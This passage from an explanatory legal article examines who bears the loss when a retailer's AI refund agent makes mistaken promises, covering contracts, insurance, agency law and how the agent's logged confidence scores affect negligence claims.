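Once the retailer has paid the customer, it can try to recover the money from its vendor, the company that sold it the agent. Whether it succeeds usually depends more on their contract than on who was at fault. The contract may include an indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's loss, or a liability cap, which limits what a company has to pay. Neither affects the customer, who didn't sign the contract.

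Suppose the agent promises refunds on 500 clearance cameras, and the retailer honours them all. After reselling the cameras, the retailer has lost $60,000. A court might put 40% of the fault on the vendor for supplying an overconfident agent, which would make the vendor's share $24,000. But if the contract caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees of $10,000, the retailer recovers only $10,000 and loses $50,000. If the retailer's insurance covers losses above $15,000, the insurer pays $35,000 and the retailer bears $15,000. If the policy excludes errors by AI systems, the retailer bears all $50,000.

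The vendor may have bought the model from a developer whose terms also cap its liability. The retailer usually has no contract with that developer, and courts are often reluctant to make one company compensate another for purely financial losses caused by negligence. The developer may therefore pay nothing, even if its model was the main cause of the loss. Under the Product Liability Directive, companies can't use a contract to limit what an injured person may claim, but they can agree on how to divide the loss among themselves.

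Reed Smith advises companies to check their contracts for indemnities, rights of recourse, responsibility for safety updates, and access to the information they would need to defend against a claim. For example, if a customer alleges that a retailer used an unreliable agent, the retailer may need the vendor's calibration tests to show that it had reason to trust the agent. Reed Smith also recommends checking product liability, cyber and technology insurance for exclusions.

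Records of an agent's uncertainty can affect both the vendor's indemnity and the retailer's insurance. If the vendor's instructions required human review below 95% confidence and the retailer set its threshold at 85%, the vendor will argue that its indemnity doesn't apply. An insurer may refuse to pay if the retailer knew from an audit that one refund in five was wrong and didn't disclose this when it bought the policy. Liability policies also commonly exclude harm that the policyholder expected. If a retailer had calculated that its agent would make 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases, the insurer could argue that they weren't accidents. A court might well reject that argument, since insurers routinely cover predictable rates of accidents, but the retailer would do better to settle the point in the policy.

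Unlike everyone else in this chain, the employee who approved the refund is a legal agent. They consented to work for the retailer, so agency law applies to them directly. If they approve a refund within their authority, the retailer has made that decision. If they exceed their limit, the customer may still rely on their apparent authority, and the retailer may have a claim against the employee. Customers rarely need to sue an employee, because an employer is generally liable for wrongs that its staff commit in the course of their work.

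The retailer may not be able to recover much from the employee either. California's Labor Code, for example, requires employers to cover losses that employees incur as a direct consequence of doing their jobs. An employee who missed a problem at the end of a long queue is therefore more likely to be fired than to pay for the camera.

### Does recorded doubt protect the retailer or expose it?

The 70% confidence score in the agent's log could show both that the retailer monitors its agent carefully and that its system had rated the promise as doubtful. Neither *Moffatt* nor the Munich ruling depended on a record of confidence, so lawyers have to argue from general principles. How much the score matters depends on the kind of claim.

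| Claim | Does the 70% matter? | How settled is this? |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Hardly, because the retailer owes what it promised however sure the agent was | Largely settled |
| Negligence, including misrepresentation | Yes, as evidence of what the retailer could foresee and whether it should have checked | The principle is settled, but its use with confidence scores is not |
| Defective product | Not for fault, which is irrelevant, but perhaps for whether the product was defective | Fault is settled, the rest is open |
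| Punitive damages or regulators' penalties | Yes, because ignoring a known risk is worse than missing it | The principle is settled, but its use with confidence scores is not |

The argument for liability is simplest in negligence, because a retailer can hardly call a mistake unforeseeable when its own software had estimated a 30% chance of it. The Restatement also makes a principal liable for carelessly selecting, supervising or keeping a legal agent, and Kolt suggests a comparable rule for AI agents. Under such a rule, a retailer that kept using an agent after an audit found it wrong one time in five would resemble an employer who kept a clerk known to make frequent mistakes. Knowledge matters to regulators too. Brinsa recounts that in a 2024 case about an AI writing tool, Ferguson argued that a provider should be liable for its customers' deception only if it "knows or has reason to know"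 about it.

Measuring risk could help protect a company because it is part of taking care. Riedl and Desai argue that good practice can sometimes shield a company from liability, and give eBay as an example. The jeweller Tiffany sued eBay over counterfeits on its site and lost. eBay was spending almost $20 million a year on trust and safety, and had a system for detecting counterfeits that no law required. A retailer could similarly show that it audits its agent, uses the results to set a threshold, and sends doubtful cases to a person.

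The eBay case also indicates the limits of this protection. The appeal court held that eBay's general knowledge of counterfeits on its site wasn't enough to make it liable, and that Tiffany had to show that eBay knew about particular listings. That was a trademark case, so it doesn't directly apply to negligence. But an agent's confidence score applies to a particular promise, so it is more like knowledge of a particular listing. Following common practice isn't a complete defence either. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although carrying them wasn't general practice in the industry.

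How the retailer used the agent's confidence figure is therefore likely to matter more than the figure itself. Suppose the agent refuses refund requests, and each wrong refusal costs a customer $240. If the agent is 70% sure of a refusal, the expected harm is $72, and the retailer could have prevented it with a $12 review. Under the Learned Hand test, the log is then strong evidence of negligence. If the agent is 97% sure, the expected harm is $7.20, and the same log supports the decision not to review. The customer is still entitled to any refund that was due, but the retailer has a good defense against a negligence claim.

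This answer fails if an audit has already shown the retailer that its agent is overconfident. Miscalibration could also make the developer's position worse. A deployer can arrange reviews for an agent that is often unsure but reports it accurately, so such an agent may be as safe as people are entitled to expect. The deployer loses that precaution if the agent reports 97% confidence when it is right 80% of the time. A claimant could argue that this miscalibration is itself a defect, although no settled rule requires a court to agree.

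Written calculations can also count against a company in court when people get hurt. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a fire in a Ford Pinto. The evidence indicated that Ford's managers knew the fuel system was dangerous and decided against cheap repairs to save money. A retailer can probably defend a calculation that accepts a small risk of a late refund, but a company whose agent handles medicines or brakes shouldn't expect a jury to accept the same reasoning.

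The retailer might reply that nobody read the log before the agent made its promise. This would be a poor defence if the agent were a human clerk, because the law generally treats a principal as knowing what its legal agents know about their work. It is unclear whether that rule extends to software, and there is no agreed answer to Kolt's question about what an AI agent "knows". The customer may not need an answer, because negligence also covers what a careful retailer should have known. This retailer only had to set up an alert in its own log to find out about low scores.

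Not recording confidence at all, as a cautious lawyer might therefore suggest, is unlikely to help much. A customer could argue that a careful retailer would have measured its agent's reliability, and an expert could test the same model to find out how often it errs. Deleting records once a lawsuit is likely is riskier still, since American courts can penalise a party for destroying evidence. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court can presume a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence.

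The retailer would also lose the records that help it. Suppose that over a year the agent reports low confidence in 2,000 cases, and the retailer sends 1,990 of them to a reviewer but misses ten because of a software fault. The retailer can use the log to show that the ten were exceptions. Without it, a customer among the ten could plausibly claim that the retailer never checked anything.
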